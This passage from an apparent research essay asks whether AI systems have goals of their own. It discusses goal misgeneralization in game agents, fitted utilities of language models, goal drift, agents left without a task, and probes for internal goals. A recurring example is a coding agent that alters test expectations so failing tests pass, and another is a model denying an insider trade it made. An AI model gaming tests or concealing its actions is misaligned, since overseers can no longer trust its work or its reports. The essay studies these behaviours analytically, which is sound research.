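A system's score depends heavily on which goal researchers measure it against. Any predictable system can get the maximum score if its supposed goal is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. For the coding agent, better goals to measure would be passing the tests and producing correct dates. Fixing the leap-year mistake serves both, so to tell them apart, researchers would have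 to include tasks on which the two goals conflict.

The measure also does not reliably separate ends from means. If an agent's actions can affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the agent will score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. The score describes behaviour only under the conditions measured, so it can mislead researchers when two possible goals have always coincided.

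### Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

Some of the clearest experiments on this problem use simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, in which a player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

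An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. That small advantage may come only from the agent being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

Langosco and colleagues found similar errors in other games. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem, so it had learned to follow the colour and not the shape. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening the chests. After training where keys were scarce, it collected every key when they were plentiful before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes even tried to collect the keys displayed in its inventory at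 the corner of the screen.

These agents had not simply broken down. Langosco and colleagues compared how probable a system's path would be if it were seeking a goal with how probable it would be if the system were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a system which reliably went to the wrong square was seeking a goal, and 0.07 for a system that got stuck.

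It is less clear that each agent had one goal. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its moves and another, the critic, that estimated future reward and guided the first part's training. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave its highest estimates when the player was touching the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the player went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

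The original training gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand side. More varied training largely removes the error. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels helped a great deal. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could also find coins elsewhere.

The experiments refute the simplest version of the claim that a machine's ends are its maker's, because the researchers wanted coins and rewarded nothing else. The machine's ends may still come from people less directly, since the researchers also built the levels in which running right always led to the coin. Langosco and colleagues compare the agents to humans, who tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution favoured these desires because they led to descendants.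 People still regard their hunger as their own, so a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its training rewarded doesn't show whose goal it is.

### What language models choose

Researchers can ask language models directly about a wide range of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a statistical model to the answers, in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. The larger the gap between two averages relative to this variation, the more consistently the language model should choose the outcome with the higher average. If the gap equals the combined standard deviation, it should do so about 84 per cent of the time.

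This model fitted larger language models better. The largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, the fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

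Consistent answers can have a trivial cause, though. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) tested choices between options with different features and prices, and found that one small model always picked whichever option came first. GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. Presenting the options in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, cancels this effect.

The effects of context are harder to cancel out. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models while the models were supposedly writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or had no particular task. The models' broad ranking of outcomes stayed much the same, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. In a separate test that compared countries,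 Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model was the least, so greater capability did not make choices more stable.

Not every shift in the model's rankings is a change of preference. A person writing a video script for somebody else also chooses what suits the script, without any change in what they want. But the model may likewise be producing what suits a questionnaire when it answers the neutral question, so this comparison doesn't support the claim that the original rankings revealed what the model wants.

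*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found another inconsistency in models that choose investments. Their attitudes to risk made economic sense, but adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the original two often changed the relative odds of the models choosing each of those two. People make this mistake too, so it is stronger evidence that the models aren't perfectly rational than that they lack preferences.

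In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for outcomes that it ranks highly. They first confirmed that seven models had coherent rankings, as the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without access to the sponsor's promise.

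| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Added plea for a strong effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance, and the plea for effort shows that the models could have done better. Choosing an outcome in a questionnaire therefore isn't good evidence that the outcome motivates the model elsewhere. Promised consequences may still matter sometimes, because the models did worse work for harmful causes. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so that effect may come from safety training. Equal quality also doesn't always imply indifference, since a conscientious translator works equally well for a charity she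 likes and one she doesn't.

### Long tasks and no task at all

An agent with a goal should also keep to it over time. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave language-model agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to pressure to pursue competing goals. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting. But every model drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the text as it got longer. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how much current agents drift. They do suggest how an agent can drift when its goal is a piece of text and all the text after it also influences what the agent does.

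Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the task altogether. He ran six models three times each. In every run the agent went through ten cycles, with a memory it could write to and a human operator it could message. The runs fell into three patterns:

- In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One designed an algorithm based on ants that leave warning scents, and wrote a program for it that it had no means of running.
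- In four, it experimented on itself. One predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong.
- In seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

All three runs of GPT-5 and all three of o3 produced projects, while all three of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Since every model got the same prompt, the differences must come from the models or their settings. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and design rather than genuine self-awareness. He set most models to reply with low randomness, which makes repeated runs more alike.

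The agents had less freedom than the paper's title suggests. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, and a program restarted it after every cycle, so exploring was close to an assigned task. Running the same models with a prompt that did not mention exploration, or that allowed them to stop, would show how much of the activity came from the prompt's wording.

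### Looking for goals inside a network

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities in the models' internal activity. They recorded a model's activity as it processed a description of an outcome, then trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict from that activity how the model would rank the outcome. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted to the choices themselves.

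The result shows that the activity contains information about the rankings, but not that the model uses it to choose. Brette raised the same objection to neuroscientists who find that a cell's firing varies with a stimulus. Stronger evidence would come from changing the activity and seeing the behaviour change to match, as happens when researchers stimulate the barn owl's map of space.

In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network that navigates mazes and found eleven channels, or groups of units, that tracked the position of a piece of cheese in the maze. By altering these channels, they could partly redirect the network to other places, which is good evidence that it stored a target and used it. They also found that the network pursued different goals in different circumstances, so the cheese channels did not control everything it did.

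In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose using probes to measure how rigid a language model agent's preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal, and then adjusting each of these by adding to the network's activity. They have not tested the proposal.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* adds that a genuine goal mechanism should stabilise goal information as well as store it. A researcher could test for this by disturbing the stored target and checking whether the system restores it. A thermostat would fail this test because it doesn't turn its dial back after someone moves it.

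### The same behaviour from different sources

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and conceal the trade, although nothing in the system favours deception. Language models also choose words partly at random, so a single deceptive answer may be a fluke to which the model assigned a low probability.

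A consistent preference for a false answer isn't enough to show that a model is pursuing a goal. Shkolnikov suggests comparing a model that denies a trade it made with one that confesses to a trade it didn't make. Both answers are false, but only the denial protects the profit. If the model favours the false answer only when it protects the profit, that is evidence that the profit influences its choice. The programmer could use the same method on her coding agent. If it changes the expected dates as often in tests that already pass as in tests that fail, it isn't changing them to make the tests pass.

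If the agent does change them in order to pass, the aim could still have several sources.

| Possible source | Intervention | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Ask for correct dates instead of passing tests | The agent stops altering tests |
| Training | Train one copy where it can edit the tests and another where it can't | Only the copy that could edit tests learns to alter them |
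| A stable internal objective | Vary the prompts and jobs, then change the suspected target inside the network | The tendency survives new prompts but changes with the target |

More than one row can be true at once. Training may create a tendency that appears only after certain prompts, or a stable objective that persists under nearly all prompts. The interventions are still useful because the programmer can use them to decide whether to rewrite her prompt or ask the developers to change the training.

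Shkolnikov sets a higher standard, counting a deceptive strategy as the model's own only if it originates independently in the model and not in its context or training. But everything a model does depends on its context and training, so it is hard to see what could meet this standard. People would also have trouble meeting it, since their aims depend on inheritance, upbringing and circumstances.

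If every intervention pointed to a stable internal objective of passing tests, Dennett would need no further evidence that the agent had that goal. Jonas would object that the agent loses nothing when a test fails, and Jaeger would object that people chose the training. An experimenter could investigate both objections by checking whether the agent's continued existence depends on its success and by tracing what the developers rewarded. All three could accept the results and still disagree about whether the goal was the agent's own, because they disagree about which of these facts would make it so.
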